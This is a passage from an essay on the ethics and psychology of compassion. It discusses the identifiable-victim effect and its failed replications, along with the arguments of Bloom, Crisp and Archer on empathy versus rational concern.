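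A related claim, the *identifiable-victim effect*, is that people give more to a particular person than to victims they know only as a statistic. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid 121 people $5 each and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.17. When the researchers first explained the effect to other participants, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, but gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed.

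These effects have not held up well. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found a correlation of only 0.05 between having an identifiable victim and giving, which would explain 0.25% of the variation in giving. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people online and found no effect. Feldman and other colleagues also failed to reproduce Kogut and Ritov's result. Marcus Butts and colleagues (2019) did find compassion fade when they pooled earlier studies, with people helping larger groups somewhat less. But pooled results can reflect the biases of the studies they combine, so it is safer to say that concern grows much too slowly as the number of people in need rises than that it shrinks.

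Calling this growth "too slow" assumes that numbers count. Taurek would not think it a mistake to give as much for one child as for eight, although even he could not defend giving less to each child because there were others. The bird survey shows how people respond to large numbers, but we need an argument like Parfit's to conclude that they should respond differently.

### Sharing pain or caring about it

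In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to point it at people who are attractive, nearby or like ourselves. He recommends "rational compassion", a concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning, without sharing their feelings. This is compatible with Goetz and colleagues' definition of compassion, which does not require shared feeling.

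Roger Crisp reached a similar view in *Compassion and Beyond* (2008). He pointed out that chance often decides whom we pity. Someone who happens to switch on a report about a famine may give to famine relief, but if she had watched another channel, she might have given to people with a tropical disease. We also feel more for people who resemble us, so the compassion of the well-off may go to others who are well-off. Crisp concluded that a virtuous person should act from rational concern instead. (His compassionate spectator of 2003 had already left the everyday emotion behind.)

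The philosopher Alfred Archer, in a chapter for *The Moral Psychology of Compassion* (2018), accepts that compassion has these faults but thinks rational concern cannot fully replace it. By compassion he means sharing someone's unpleasant feelings through imagining their suffering. Since a compassionate person feels some of the pain herself, she relieves her own pain by relieving theirs, and so has less to lose by doing what is right. Compassion also holds her attention. Archer borrows Butler's comparison with hunger and pain, without which we would neglect our bodies even though we know they need food and care. Archer also argues that someone who shares a patient's feelings can reassure her that somebody has noticed. The philosopher Havi Carel has described feeling lonely and powerless when a health professional tested her without any sign of sympathy.

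Archer's first point is the weakest. A person who helps to relieve her own pain can relieve it just as well by leaving, like the women who thought Elaine was different from them, or like Dora. Her pain will lead her to help only if she cannot leave or also cares about the sufferer. Archer's second point is partly an empirical claim, and Small and colleagues' result gives it some support, since careful thought lowered gifts to Rokia and did not produce the wider concern that Bloom hopes for. But that result comes from one of the experiments that failed to replicate. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) reject the choice between reasoning and empathy in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*.

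Archer's third point holds even if Bloom and Crisp are right about how to allocate help, because being understood benefits the patient. The charity could decide Sheri's place on the list by rules it wrote before anyone heard her voice. Whoever tells her she has to wait should still be able to imagine how she will feel.
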